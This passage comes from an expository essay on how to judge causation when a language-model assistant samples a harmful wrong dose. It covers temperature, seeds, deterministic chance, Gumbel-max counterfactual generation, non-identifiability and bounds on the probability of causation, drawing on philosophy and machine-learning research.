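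If a developer fixes the seed for everyone and the software then behaves identically each time, every patient who sends exactly this question gets "8". Choosing another seed would probably help all of them.

### The temperature setting

Unlike the seed, the temperature is something that people choose for a reason. The contrast here is sampling at temperature 1 rather than greedy decoding. The effect of that choice depends on whether the dangerous token is also the most probable one. Suppose that for a second medicine the correct answer is again 4, but the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "4" a probability of 0.4. If patients respond to an "8" as before, the figures are:

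| Case | Chance of "8", greedy | Chance of "8", sampling | Chance of harm, greedy | Chance of harm, sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "8" has probability 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| "8" has probability 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

In the original example, the decision to sample was a cause of the harm, because greedy decoding would have printed "4" and the patient would almost certainly have stayed well. Fenton-Glynn's inequality also holds, since the probability of harm is 0.009 with sampling and 0.001 with greedy decoding. Adding the printed "8" or the eight tablets widens the gap.

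Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 would also count as a cause, even though "8" was already possible at 0.5. The increase makes "8" about fifty times as likely. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* has a close parallel, in which the bomb wired to a Geiger counter also has a dial that sets how many clicks will trigger it. Someone turns the dial to require fewer clicks, and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial was a cause of the explosion, although the bomb might have exploded anyway.

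It is less clear how much responsibility this places on whoever chose the setting. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine someone who drops a match two hundred feet from a gas station. The match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and starts a fire there. They think this person bears less responsibility than someone who drops a match beside the pump, and their method lets an analyst give less weight to such unlikely causal routes. Comparing a one-in-fifty draw to the squirrel has some force for a single patient. But an assistant that answers this question a million times will print "8" about 20,000 times, and whoever chose the setting could have predicted that.

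With the second medicine, the decision to sample lowered the chance of harm from 0.4 to 0.24. Raising the temperature further would have lowered it a little more (the chance of "8" is about 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.55 at temperature 2). If the sampler prints "8" and the patient comes to harm, the decision to sample fails the but-for test, because greedy decoding would also have printed "8". It also fails Fenton-Glynn's inequality if the causal model has a single variable for the decoding method, because 0.24 is less than 0.4.

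In this case, Lewis's chains wrongly imply that the decision to sample was a cause of a harm that it made less likely. Suppose the sampler outputs "8" if it draws a number below 0.6 and "4" if it draws one above, and it drew 0.3. The harm depended on the "8", and the "8" depended on the sampler drawing a number below 0.6. That draw depended on the decision to sample, because greedy decoding draws no number.

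Lee and Bareinboim's light switch raises the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a variant with two bulbs, the left one broken. If someone flips the switch from left to right, the current takes the same path as with two working bulbs, but this time flipping the switch is a cause of the light, because the room would otherwise have stayed dark.

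Greedy decoding corresponds to the left bulb. It would have led to the same "8" for the second medicine but not for the first. To tell whether the decision to sample was a cause, an investigator therefore needs to know both what the sampler did and which token the model ranked first.

### Is a seeded draw a matter of chance?

The figures in the table treat the draw as chancy, even though the seed had already settled it. Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that in a deterministic world the only chances are 0 and 1, because nothing in between can do what chances are supposed to do. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, defends the opposite view and sets out three of Schaffer's arguments. Applied to the sampler, they run roughly like this:

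- Chances should guide how confident people are. Someone who knew the code, the seed and the number of earlier draws could work out that "8" was coming, and should have been certain of it.
- Anything with a chance above 0 has to be possible, given the laws and everything that has happened so far. With that code and that seed, "4" wasn't possible.
- Chances follow from the laws together with what has happened so far. If the laws are deterministic, they give only 0 or 1.

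Glynn replies that an event's chance is relative to a level of description. Mendel's laws of inheritance give a 0.1875 chance that a certain cross between pea plants will produce round, green peas. Those laws could hold in a deterministic world, where the complete physical state before the cross already fixes the colour and shape of the peas. The chance is then 0.1875 at the level of genetics and 0 or 1 at the level of physics. These chances are consistent, just as an event can have one chance on Monday and another on Tuesday.

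This answers the argument about confidence, because people who use the genetic chance to set their confidence have to leave out information that directly reveals the outcome, and the physical details do reveal it. The argument about possibility has a similar answer, since Mendel's laws permit round, green peas even if the physics doesn't. List and Pivato (2015) also use a formal model in *Emergent chance* to argue that higher-level chance is more than a measure of ignorance, even though the lower-level facts fix the higher-level ones.

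On this view, "8" had a chance of 0.02 at the level that includes only the prompt, the model and the temperature, and a chance of 1 at the level that also includes the seed. It's not obvious that these are two levels. Glynn doesn't claim that a single level can have both deterministic laws and chances between 0 and 1, and a seed is much closer to a token than particles are to peas, since it is a number in the same program and a developer can often set it.

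The best reason to treat them as separate is that people can describe, test and predict the assistant's behaviour without mentioning seeds, but this works only while the seeds vary. If a developer fixes the seed, every patient who sends this question gets the same draw, and 0.02 no longer matches any pattern in the answers.

The generator's numbers look random, but that doesn't settle the dispute about chance, which concerns the process that produces them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, no infinite sequence that an algorithm can compute is random in the strict mathematical sense, but that definition also applies to the sequence rather than the process.

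Glynn argues that, on Schaffer's view, no cause can raise the chance of its effect. If everything that happens had a chance of 1, the probability of an effect given that its cause didn't happen would be undefined, because the standard formula would divide by zero. Glynn concedes that this won't persuade people who reject the formula. Structural causal models avoid the problem because an intervention can set a variable to a value that had no chance of occurring. They then compare a chance of 1 with the cause to a chance of 0 without it, which is the same as the but-for test.

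So for Schaffer, sampling rather than greedy decoding raised the chance of the patient's "8" from 0 to 1, and sampling was still a cause. The 0.02 would measure how confident someone who didn't know the seed should have been. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* predicts that opponents of deterministic chance will accept everyday statements about chance if they are reinterpreted in some way like this. Whether or not 0.02 is a real chance, it is the right figure for judging the decision to sample, since whoever made that decision didn't know which seed this patient would get.

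The two views differ more over the second medicine. Glynn can say that sampling made the injured patient safer, because it lowered the chance of "8" from 1 to 0.6. On Schaffer's view, sampling made no difference to that patient, whose seed led to "8" anyway, though it spared about four in ten of the other patients.

Whether the temperature setting caused the original "8" can even depend on which level of chance is used. Suppose the temperature had been 2 instead of 1, with the earlier words unchanged. Draws from 0 to 0.803 would then have given "4", draws from 0.803 to 0.918 would have given "8", and the rest would have given "2", so the draw of 0.98 would have produced the harmless "2". At the level that includes the seed, choosing temperature 1 over 2 therefore raised the chance of "8" from 0 to 1. At the level that leaves out the seed, the same choice lowered the chance from 0.115 to 0.02.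 Glynn accepts chances at both levels and leaves open which of them a cause has to raise.

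## What changes when the random numbers are held fixed?

If the seed counts as part of the situation, the question "would this patient have read '4' at a lower temperature?" has a definite answer, and an investigator can find it by changing the temperature while keeping the noise fixed. Two research groups independently worked out how to do this for language models in 2024. Chatzi and colleagues asked how a reply would have continued if one of its words had been different. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues asked how a text would have read if a modified version of the model had produced it.

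### One sum for each token

The structural equations for the token loop leave the sampler's rule, $f_T$, open. Both groups chose one known as Gumbel-max:

$$T_i = \underset{t}{\arg\max}\,\{\log D_{i,t} + U_{i,t}\}$$

From here on, suppose the clinic's assistant uses Gumbel-max instead of the sampler in the earlier sections, which laid the tokens along a line and used a single number, 0.98. Gumbel-max gives every token $t$ in the vocabulary its own noise value, $U_{i,t}$, at every position $i$. It adds this value to the natural logarithm of the token's probability, $D_{i,t}$, and prints the token with the largest sum.

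The noise values follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. To make each value, the software takes a fraction $u$ between 0 and 1 from the generator and computes $-\ln(-\ln u)$. About 95% of the results lie between −1.3 and 3.7. In the patient's case, suppose the generator supplied 0.192 for "4", 0.973 for "8" and 0.441 for "2".

| Token | Probability | Logarithm | Noise value | Sum |
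| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "4" | 0.97 | −0.03 | −0.5 | −0.53 |
| "8" | 0.02 | −3.91 | 3.6 | −0.31 |
| "2" | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.2 | −4.41 |

The "8" wins narrowly, because an unusually high noise value made up for its low probability.

The rule looks arbitrary, but it picks each token exactly as often as the token's probability requires. The sum for "8" is below a given number $x$ with probability $\exp(-p_8 e^{-x})$, and the other tokens follow the same formula with their own probabilities. To find the chance that "8" wins, multiply the density of its sum at $x$ by the chance that both other sums are below $x$, and integrate over all $x$:

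$$P(\text{“8” wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} p_8\, e^{-x} \exp\!\big(-(p_4+p_8+p_2)\,e^{-x}\big)\,dx = p_8$$

The three probabilities in the inner bracket add up to 1. The integrand is then $p_8$ times the density of the Gumbel distribution, which integrates to 1, so the integral equals $p_8$. Over many patients, the assistant still prints "8" one time in fifty.

When the random numbers are held fixed, they determine the whole reply together with the prompt, the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the settings. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) notes that, in practice, fixing the random numbers doesn't fix the model's internal state. Real servers may not reproduce that state exactly.

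### Three but-for questions about one patient

An investigator can now change one thing, keep the three noise values and add up again. Take three changes:

- The operator sets the temperature to 0.5.
- The clinic adds an instruction to double-check doses, which moves the probabilities of "4", "8" and "2" to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005.
- The clinic adds an instruction to answer in one short sentence, which moves them to 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06.

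Assume that the words before the number come out the same each time.

| Change | Sum for "4" | Sum for "8" | Sum for "2" | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.53 | −0.31 | −4.41 | "8" |
| Temperature 0.5 | −0.50 | −4.16 | −8.95 | "4" |
| Instruction to double-check | −0.52 | −0.60 | −5.10 | "4" |
| Instruction to be brief | −0.61 | 0.38 | −2.61 | "8" |

Each row shows whether one choice was a but-for cause of the "8". The patient would have read "4" if the temperature had been 0.5 instead of 1, or if the assistant had been instructed to double-check doses. Omitting the instruction to be brief was not a but-for cause, because the assistant would have printed "8" with that instruction too.

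Comparing the noise values gives these answers more quickly. The noise value for "8" is 4.1 higher than the one for "4", so "8" wins whenever the odds of "4" against "8" are below $e^{4.1}$, or about 60 to 1. The original odds were 48.5 to 1. The instruction to double-check raises them to about 65 to 1, which is just enough for "4" to win. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 would also have changed the outcome, since it flips at about 0.95.

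With the random numbers held fixed, an instruction's effect on a single output can differ sharply from its effect on the probabilities. The instruction to double-check lowers the chance of "8" only from 0.02 to 0.015, so it would spare few patients, but it would have spared this one. The instruction to be brief doubles the chance of "8" but would have made no difference for this patient.

With Gumbel-max, a change can switch the output to a different token only if that token's probability has grown relative to the original token's. The instruction to double-check cuts the probability of "8" by a quarter and that of "2" by half, so it could never have turned this "8" into a "2", whatever the noise values were. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability and consider it desirable, though not every sampling rule has it. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token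 Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch, a widely used software library, already uses Gumbel-max by default to sample from a list of probabilities.

### Saving the noise

An operator who wants to answer such questions later needs the noise values used for the reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token reply uses 50 million of them. The algorithm that Chatzi and colleagues propose instead saves the state of the random number generator at each position, meaning the internal numbers from which it computes its next values. In PyTorch, that takes 16 whole numbers per position, or 8,000 for the whole reply, and the software can recompute the noise from them.

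To find out how a reply would have continued after a different token at position $i$, the algorithm copies the original text up to that point and inserts the replacement. At each later position $j$ it restores the saved state, recomputes the noise values $u_j$, and applies the sampler's rule to the network's probabilities for the edited text:

$$S_j = S_{j-1} \circ f_T\big(f_D(S_{j-1}),\, u_j\big)$$

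The probabilities are new at every step, and only the noise comes from the original run.

As with the favourite-colour reply, reusing the seed isn't a substitute for saving the generator's states. Count each word of "The safe maximum per day is 8" as one token, so that "8" is the seventh. If an investigator replaces "8" with "4" and restarts the generator from the old seed, the eighth token is sampled with the noise originally used to pick "The". With saved states, it is sampled with the noise for the eighth position.

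The new reply can still become misaligned with the original later. If the original continued "Spread them over the day" and the new one begins "You can spread them over the day", every word after the first two gets noise that belonged to a different part of the sentence. De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, encountered this problem when they used shared noise to make a model's answers to similar questions more alike. They solved it by tying the noise to the token rather than the position. The token just printed gets a fresh noise value, and every other token keeps a rescaled version of its old one. They proved that this leaves the probability of each individual reply unchanged.

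The test of the recycling method used 300 questions, each paired with a paraphrase. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the average similarity of the paired answers was 71 out of 100 with independent noise, 77 with noise shared by position and 80 with the recycled noise. The version tuned to follow instructions gained less, from 86 to 87. The recycling method helps with a past incident only if the assistant was already sampling this way when it happened.

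### When nobody saved the noise

If the clinic kept only the text, an investigator can still narrow down what the noise must have been, since it has to be noise that leads to "8". Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how to sample from the noise values that fit an observed text. With log-probabilities as the starting point, the procedure at each position is:

1. Draw the winning sum from the Gumbel distribution.
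2. For every other token, draw a sum from the Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log-probability, allowing only values below the winning sum.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its sum. What remains is its noise value.

For the printed "8", the first step might give 0.4, and the second −0.6 for "4" and −4.0 for "2". The noise values are then about 4.31 for "8", −0.57 for "4" and 0.61 for "2". These values explain the "8" as well as the true ones do. But with the instruction to double-check, they give sums of 0.11 for "8" and −0.59 for "4", so the assistant would still have printed "8", whereas with the true noise it printed "4".

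One reconstruction therefore settles nothing, and the investigator has to repeat the procedure many times and count. For a single token, a theorem by de Mijolla and colleagues gives the result directly. If $p$ stands for the original probabilities and $q$ for the changed ones, the chance that the same noise picks token $k$ from both is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i \neq k} \max\!\left(\dfrac{p_i}{p_k},\, \dfrac{q_i}{q_k}\right)}$$

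For "8" and the instruction to double-check, this is 1/(1 + 65.3 + 0.5), or about 0.015. The investigator already knows that the first pick was "8", so they must divide this by 0.02, which gives 0.75.

| Change | Output with the true noise | Chance "8" would still have appeared, noise inferred | Chance of "8" in a fresh run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 0.5 | "4" | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Instruction to double-check | "4" | 0.75 | 0.015 |
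| Instruction to be brief | "8" | 0.98 | 0.04 |

If the noise is lost, the investigator can still be 98% confident that the lower temperature would have prevented the "8". But their best estimate is that the instruction to double-check probably wouldn't have helped, when in fact it would have.

The figures in the middle column are much higher than those in the last, and Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the last column is right for a changed prompt. If we treat the sampler as truly random, what it did with one prompt carries no information about what it would have done with another, so we can learn what the model might have said by running it on the new prompt. On this view, the middle column is higher because Gumbel-max adds a bias towards the original output. The bias is useful for some purposes, but it makes it harder to find a small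 change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer.

This is a serious objection to the middle column, especially if nobody knows which rule the sampler used, but it is much weaker against the results with the true noise. If the sampler did use Gumbel-max and the operator saved the generator's states, "4" is what the software would have printed. Beckers accepts that knowing the noise values and the sampler's details would make the answer definite. Beckers considers this impractical because a language model keeps no record of the steps in its computation, but the saved states are such a record.

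### How much of a text the noise carries over

Chatzi and colleagues first tried their method on a story. They asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B for a short fantasy tale about a captain. It produced one about Captain Lyra, who finds the wish-granting Golden Isle, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. They then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and regenerated the rest.

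With fresh random numbers, the story diverged within a few words and became one about a sea goddess and the secret of eternal youth. When the original random numbers were reused, Maeve's story matched Lyra's almost word for word until she found the island, where she wished for her lost love, who came back to her, and the story ended happily. Because the random numbers were the same, the new ending came from the change of name, which most readers would consider irrelevant to the plot. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of Lyra's ship changed only the last few words.

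To test the result beyond one story, the researchers repeated the comparison on 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots, using Llama 3 and another model of the same size, Ministral 8B. In each reply they replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half. They generated the rest once with new random numbers and once with the original ones, then counted the edits needed to turn each new ending back into the original. For both models, reusing the original random numbers gave endings closer to the original, even with top-p and top-k sampling, where the stability guarantee no longer holds.

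The method's design favours the original tokens, which makes that result less impressive. Nobody can independently observe the correct counterfactuals, so the result can't confirm that the new endings match them. But it shows that much of the difference between two runs of the same model comes from sampling noise.

In a third experiment, the researchers had Llama 3 invent census records, then changed a person's sex and generated the later entries again with the same random numbers. The invented men and women had the same median income, which hid an effect of changing sex. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and most women's incomes stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men.

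### Changing the model instead of the words

A developer can also hold the noise fixed while changing the network. After repairing the tablet error, they may want to know whether the repaired model would have printed "4" for this patient, and what else the repair changes. Ravfogel and colleagues studied the second question for several techniques for altering a model's behaviour.

Researchers used one technique to rewrite single facts in the weights of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Other techniques shifted a model's internal activity towards more truthful answers, or from text typical of men's biographies towards text typical of women's. The researchers also compared Llama 3 with its instruction-tuned version. For each pair of models, they gave the original model the first five words of 500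 random Wikipedia sentences and let it continue. They then inferred the random numbers behind each continuation and used them to generate the altered model's version.

Almost none of these sentences concerned the Louvre, koalas or the other targets, so a precise edit should have left them unchanged. The factual edits came closest, but even they changed about 10–15% of the text. In one case, instruction tuning changed the description of an Egyptian athlete from weightlifter to squash player. A small change in one token's probability can change which token is chosen, and that changes the text that follows.

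The Louvre edit also changed more than the city in sentences about the Louvre. In one, the original model wrote that the museum was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, while the edited model wrote that it was established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The edit also often failed altogether, and 45.4% of the 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris still did so. These are old or small models, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current assistant, but the method would work on any model whose probabilities the investigator can read.

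### Later uses

Corvelo Benz and colleagues changed the model while holding the random numbers fixed. Researchers comparing two models on a test normally use separate random numbers for each, so one may score higher by luck. If both models get the same random numbers, they tend to be right or wrong on the same questions, and the difference in their scores varies less from run to run. Across several standard tests, the team needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions.

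Other work also considers events outside the model. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) studied an assistant that configures a mobile phone network, and asked how the network would have performed if the operator had worded a request differently. They had a record of the noise in the assistant's sampler but not of the noise in the network, so they inferred the network noise using a simulator. In 100 test cases, their average error in predicting data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the real system with the new request. The clinic's case has the same structure, because the saved states don't determine how the patient responds.

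The most recent application is in education and doesn't concern incidents. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) wanted to show students an improved version of their own work instead of a good essay by someone else. Their system infers noise that would have led a language model to write the student's text, then reuses that noise with a prompt that asks for a higher mark. A multiplier controls how strongly the noise affects the choice of tokens. A value of 0 would give greedy decoding, and they used 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays.

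For summaries, the noise raised similarity to the student's text from 0.32 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the results matched the intended mark almost as well. For essays, similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.48, but the match with the intended mark fell from 0.61 to 0.40. Four experienced teachers compared the rewritten summaries with those from a simple prompt. Where they saw a difference in similarity, they judged the system's version closer to the student's in 62% of cases. McNichols and colleagues caution that the rewritten texts aren't counterfactuals about the student, who planned and revised rather than sampling tokens from a list.

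Even for text that a model did produce, the noise applies to tokens rather than their meanings. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, illustrate the problem with an adventure game in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the bear becomes a lion and option 2 now means facing it, noise inferred from the first choice still makes option 2 more likely, although the first choice was cautious. They propose inferring the noise for a description of the action, such as "cautious", instead of for the token.

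The same problem can arise in the tablet case. If a different prompt had led the assistant to write numbers as words, "eight" would have been a separate token with its own noise value, so the 3.6 that favoured "8" would not have affected it. If the patient had instead asked when to take the first tablet, and the hour had appeared at the same position in the reply, the 3.6 would have favoured 8 o'clock.

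## Does the answer depend on how the sampler uses its random numbers?

With Gumbel-max sampling and the patient's noise values, an instruction to answer in one short sentence would have left the "8" in place. The sampler in the first sections, which laid the tokens end to end and used a single random number, would have changed the "8" to a "2". Both samplers choose each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so we can't tell from the probabilities which answer is right.

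### One instruction, two answers

Suppose an investigator has the text and the probabilities but not the random numbers. The instruction moves the probabilities of "4", "8" and "2" from 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06. As before, assume that the words before the number stay the same. For the end-to-end sampler, the stretches are:

| Token | Original prompt | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
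| "4" | 0 to 0.97 | 0 to 0.90 |
| "8" | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| "2" | 0.99 to 1 | 0.94 to 1 |

The sampler printed "8", so its random number lay between 0.97 and 0.99. With the instruction in the prompt, any number in that range would have produced "2". The patient would certainly have read "2", so the clinic's choice of prompt was a but-for cause of the "8".

Under Gumbel-max, "8" needs a high enough noise value to overcome the odds against it. With the original prompt, the odds against "8" are 48.5 to 1 for "4" and 0.5 to 1 for "2". With the instruction, they are 22.5 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. To win both times, "8" has to overcome the longer odds against each rival, 48.5 and 1.5. This is as likely as winning a single draw in which "8", "4" and "2" have weights of 1, 48.5 and 1.5:

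$$\frac{1}{48.5 + 1 + 1.5} = \frac{1}{51} \approx 0.0196$$

The investigator knows that "8" was sampled the first time, so they divide by 0.02 and get the earlier figure of about 0.98. By this calculation, the choice of prompt almost certainly made no difference.

The order of the tokens along the line matters too. Three tokens have six possible orders. The patient would have read "8" again in the four orders that put "8" at one end, and "2" in the two that put "8" in the middle.

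Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data of the available kind can't determine it. Chatzi and colleagues point out that counterfactual tokens are non-identifiable unless one specifies how the sampler works. Running each prompt a million times would give about 2% and 4% "8"s with either sampler. The samplers differ in which outputs the two prompts produce from the same noise, and separate runs never show these pairs. Urbaniak and colleagues note that a more flexible causal model doesn't help, because many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well.

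### Counterfactual stability

Some of these mechanisms give odd answers, and one could try to exclude them. Oberst and Sontag (2019) faced this problem in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, where they asked whether hospital patients would have fared better under a computer-learned treatment policy.

In one example, the probabilities of four outcomes change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Outcome 2 occurred under the original probabilities. If an end-to-end sampler lays the outcomes along a line in numerical order, the counterfactual outcome is 3, which is strange because the change made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. Swapping outcomes 3 and 4 on the line gives outcome 4 instead, which is more reasonable.

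Counterfactual stability, the property that Gumbel-max has, excludes the strange answer. Let $p$ stand for the original probabilities and $p'$ for the changed ones. If outcome $i$ occurred, a stable mechanism can't give outcome $j$ as the counterfactual whenever

$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

The argument for this condition is that a change which only favours the outcome that occurred shouldn't prevent it. If a model produced "8", it would be odd to say that it would have produced a different token under an instruction that raises the probability of "8" and lowers that of every other token. With only two possible outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, an assumption epidemiologists already use, under which a treatment that helps on average never harms anyone.

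Stability is enough to settle the counterfactual probabilities when there are two outcomes, but it may settle very little when there are three tokens. The instruction to be brief multiplies the probability of "4" by about 0.93, that of "8" by 2 and that of "2" by 6. Stability therefore rules out a change from "8" to "4" but allows a change from "8" to "2". The end-to-end sampler and Gumbel-max both satisfy the condition here, even though the "8" would certainly have vanished under the first and almost certainly have stayed under the second.

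Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, criticise the condition itself. They imagine a treatment with three possible outcomes:

| | Bad | Better | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without treatment | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| With treatment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, so the patient's counterfactual outcome with treatment can't be "bad". But stability allows it, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves that of "bad" unchanged. The condition depends only on ratios of probabilities, not on which outcomes are worse than others. Haugh and Singal conclude that anyone who assumes stability must justify it from knowledge of the particular case.

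Another objection is to the step from stability to Gumbel-max. Oberst and Sontag proved that Gumbel-max is stable but left open whether it is the only stable general mechanism. Haugh and Singal showed that it isn't, so accepting stability gives no reason to accept the Gumbel-max answer in particular.

Top-p and top-k sampling remove the guarantee of stability, so it can also fail in ordinary deployments. Suppose the assistant uses Gumbel-max with top-k sampling and $k = 2$. With the original prompt, the sampler keeps "4" and "8". The instruction to be brief moves "2" into second place, so the sampler excludes "8" even though its probability has doubled. The patient would then have read "4" with probability about 0.88 and "2" with probability about 0.12. Under stability, the "8" could not have changed to "4", because the probability of "4" fell while that of "8" rose. The top-k cutoff also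 reverses the verdict, because without it the patient would almost certainly still have read "8".

### Finding out which sampler ran

The best response is to use the sampler that produced the reply. The investigator needs to know its sampling rule, any top-p or top-k cut and, for an end-to-end sampler, the order of the tokens. Someone can find these details by reading the code.

An engineer who controls a language model's seed can also test this by sending both prompts with the same seed and comparing the answers. Among the seeds that give "8" without the instruction to be brief, about 98% would also give "8" with it under Gumbel-max, but none would under the end-to-end sampler in the original order. The test works only if the seed reliably reproduces the draws. Oberst and Sontag are right that data can't distinguish the mechanisms when the outcomes are patients' recoveries, because nobody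 can treat the same patient twice with the same luck.

People who study language models often choose Gumbel-max for other reasons. Ravfogel and colleagues cite its simplicity and the precedent of psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of choice, in which a person gives each option a score with some random noise and picks the highest. If a sampler works this way, and each token's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution, that distribution must be Gumbel to match the softmax probabilities. This is a good argument for Gumbel noise if the sampler adds noise to scores, but it doesn't show that a particular clinic's sampler did so.

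If the random number is lost, an investigator who knows the sampler may still be able to give only a probability. With the end-to-end sampler, the instruction to double-check doses moves the range for "8" to between 0.98 and 0.995. The original number was somewhere between 0.97 and 0.99, so the chance that the sampler would still have chosen "8" is one half. Whether an investigator can give a more definite answer depends on what the provider recorded.

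### Bounds for an unknown sampler

If nobody can find out which sampler ran, the investigator can report the range of answers that fit the probabilities. Each answer is a value for the probability of necessity, often called the probability of causation. This is the probability that the outcome wouldn't have occurred without the candidate cause, given that both occurred.

Let $p$ be the probability of "8" with the original prompt and $q$ its probability after the change. The noise values that give "8" both times can't have a total probability above the smaller of $p$ and $q$. Nor can it be below $p + q - 1$, since otherwise the two sets of noise values wouldn't fit into a total probability of 1. These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which Haugh and Singal describe for the more general case. Dividing by $p$ and subtracting from 1 gives

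$$\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{q}{p}\right) \le \text{probability of necessity} \le \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1-q}{p}\right)$$

For a rare token, the upper bound is nearly always 1. The lower bound exceeds one half only if the change would have more than halved the token's probability. So to show, without knowing the sampler, that a different prompt would "more likely than not" have prevented the "8", an investigator needs a prompt that brings the probability of "8" below 0.01.

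The table gives the probability that "8" would still have appeared, which is 1 minus the probability of necessity. "Any sampler" means any sampler that matches the token probabilities.

| Change | End to end | Gumbel-max | Any sampler | Any stable sampler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Instruction to double-check | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
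| Instruction to be brief | 0 | 0.98 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The first row shows that there was at least a 98% chance that the lower temperature would have prevented this "8", whatever the sampler. For the instruction to double-check, the stability assumption raises the lower end of the range from 0 to 0.5. For the instruction to be brief, the probabilities provide no information about this patient, even if we assume stability.

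Ranges like these can be narrow enough to use in harder cases. Haugh and Singal consider a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. A court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the insurer had paid. Their model divides her history into six-month periods and includes the hidden stage of the cancer. They search over all the mechanisms that fit the model's probabilities.

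In one version, the woman had a clear scan, then no scans until she died. The probability that scans would have saved her was above 0.85 under every mechanism, and the gap between the bounds was at most about 10 percentage points. The gap fell to about 5 points under the assumption of stability, and to about 1 under the assumption that finding the cancer earlier never makes a patient worse. In another version, doctors found the cancer and began treatment one period before she died. The lower bound was close to 0, because death so soon after treatment was very unlikely unless the cancer was aggressive, and an aggressive cancer might have killed her anyway.

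The extra assumption about earlier detection comes from medicine and has no obvious counterpart for the sampler, which receives no information about which tokens are dangerous.

The uncertainty about one patient mostly disappears over many cases. In *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino*, Haugh and Singal (2024) imagine a casino that secretly switches between a fair die and one loaded towards high numbers, because high rolls earn the casino more. A court knows the rolls and the probabilities, and wants to work out how much of the casino's winnings came from cheating.

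The casino's gain from cheating is calculated by comparing each roll with what a fair die would have shown on that occasion. Subtracting a fair die's average earnings instead would ignore the luck in the actual rolls. A long run of 1s, for example, suggests that the casino mostly used the fair die and gained little by cheating. The probabilities don't determine what the fair die would have shown, so Haugh and Singal compute the smallest and largest gains that any mechanism compatible with those probabilities allows. They also prove that the average gain per roll approaches a single value as the number of rolls grows without limit.

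Similarly, in the clinic's case, adding the instruction to be brief would raise the number of patients who read "8" from about 20,000 to about 40,000 in a million, whichever sampler the assistant uses. But the sampler affects which patients those are. With Gumbel-max, about 19,600 of the original 20,000 would still read "8". With the end-to-end sampler, all of the original 20,000 would read "2", and the 40,000 would be people who had previously read "4". The choice of sampler therefore doesn't matter to a regulator deciding whether the instruction is safe, but it does matter to a court deciding one patient's claim.

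### Doing without noise variables

An investigator who uses bounds still assumes that there was a definite answer for this patient, even though it can't be found. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) drops that assumption. It allows an equation to return a set of possible values instead of the single value required in a standard structural causal model, so the model doesn't need noise variables to determine which value occurs.

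Beckers gives the example of an untreated patient who doesn't recover, where the treatment works only some of the time. A standard model has to include a hidden fact that determines whether the treatment would have worked for this patient. In a nondeterministic model, there is no such fact, and the patient might or might not have recovered with treatment. David Lewis had already criticised the idea that one of two such outcomes must be certain.

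In these models, the result still depends on what actually happened. An equation keeps its actual result if its inputs stay the same, and otherwise produces a new one. If an investigator replaces a token halfway through a reply, the words before it stay the same, and if the investigator changes nothing, the whole reply stays the same. Running the prompt again, by contrast, would give "8" only one time in fifty.

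Beckers also defines a probabilistic version, in which an equation gets a new random draw when its inputs change. When this version is applied to the instruction to be brief, "8" has a 0.04 chance, the same as in a fresh run. This avoids the non-identifiability because the answer depends only on the model's probabilities.

But it is hard to use this approach to pick out causes. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, distinguishes two ways in which an outcome $Y = y$ can depend on $X = x$, when both occurred:

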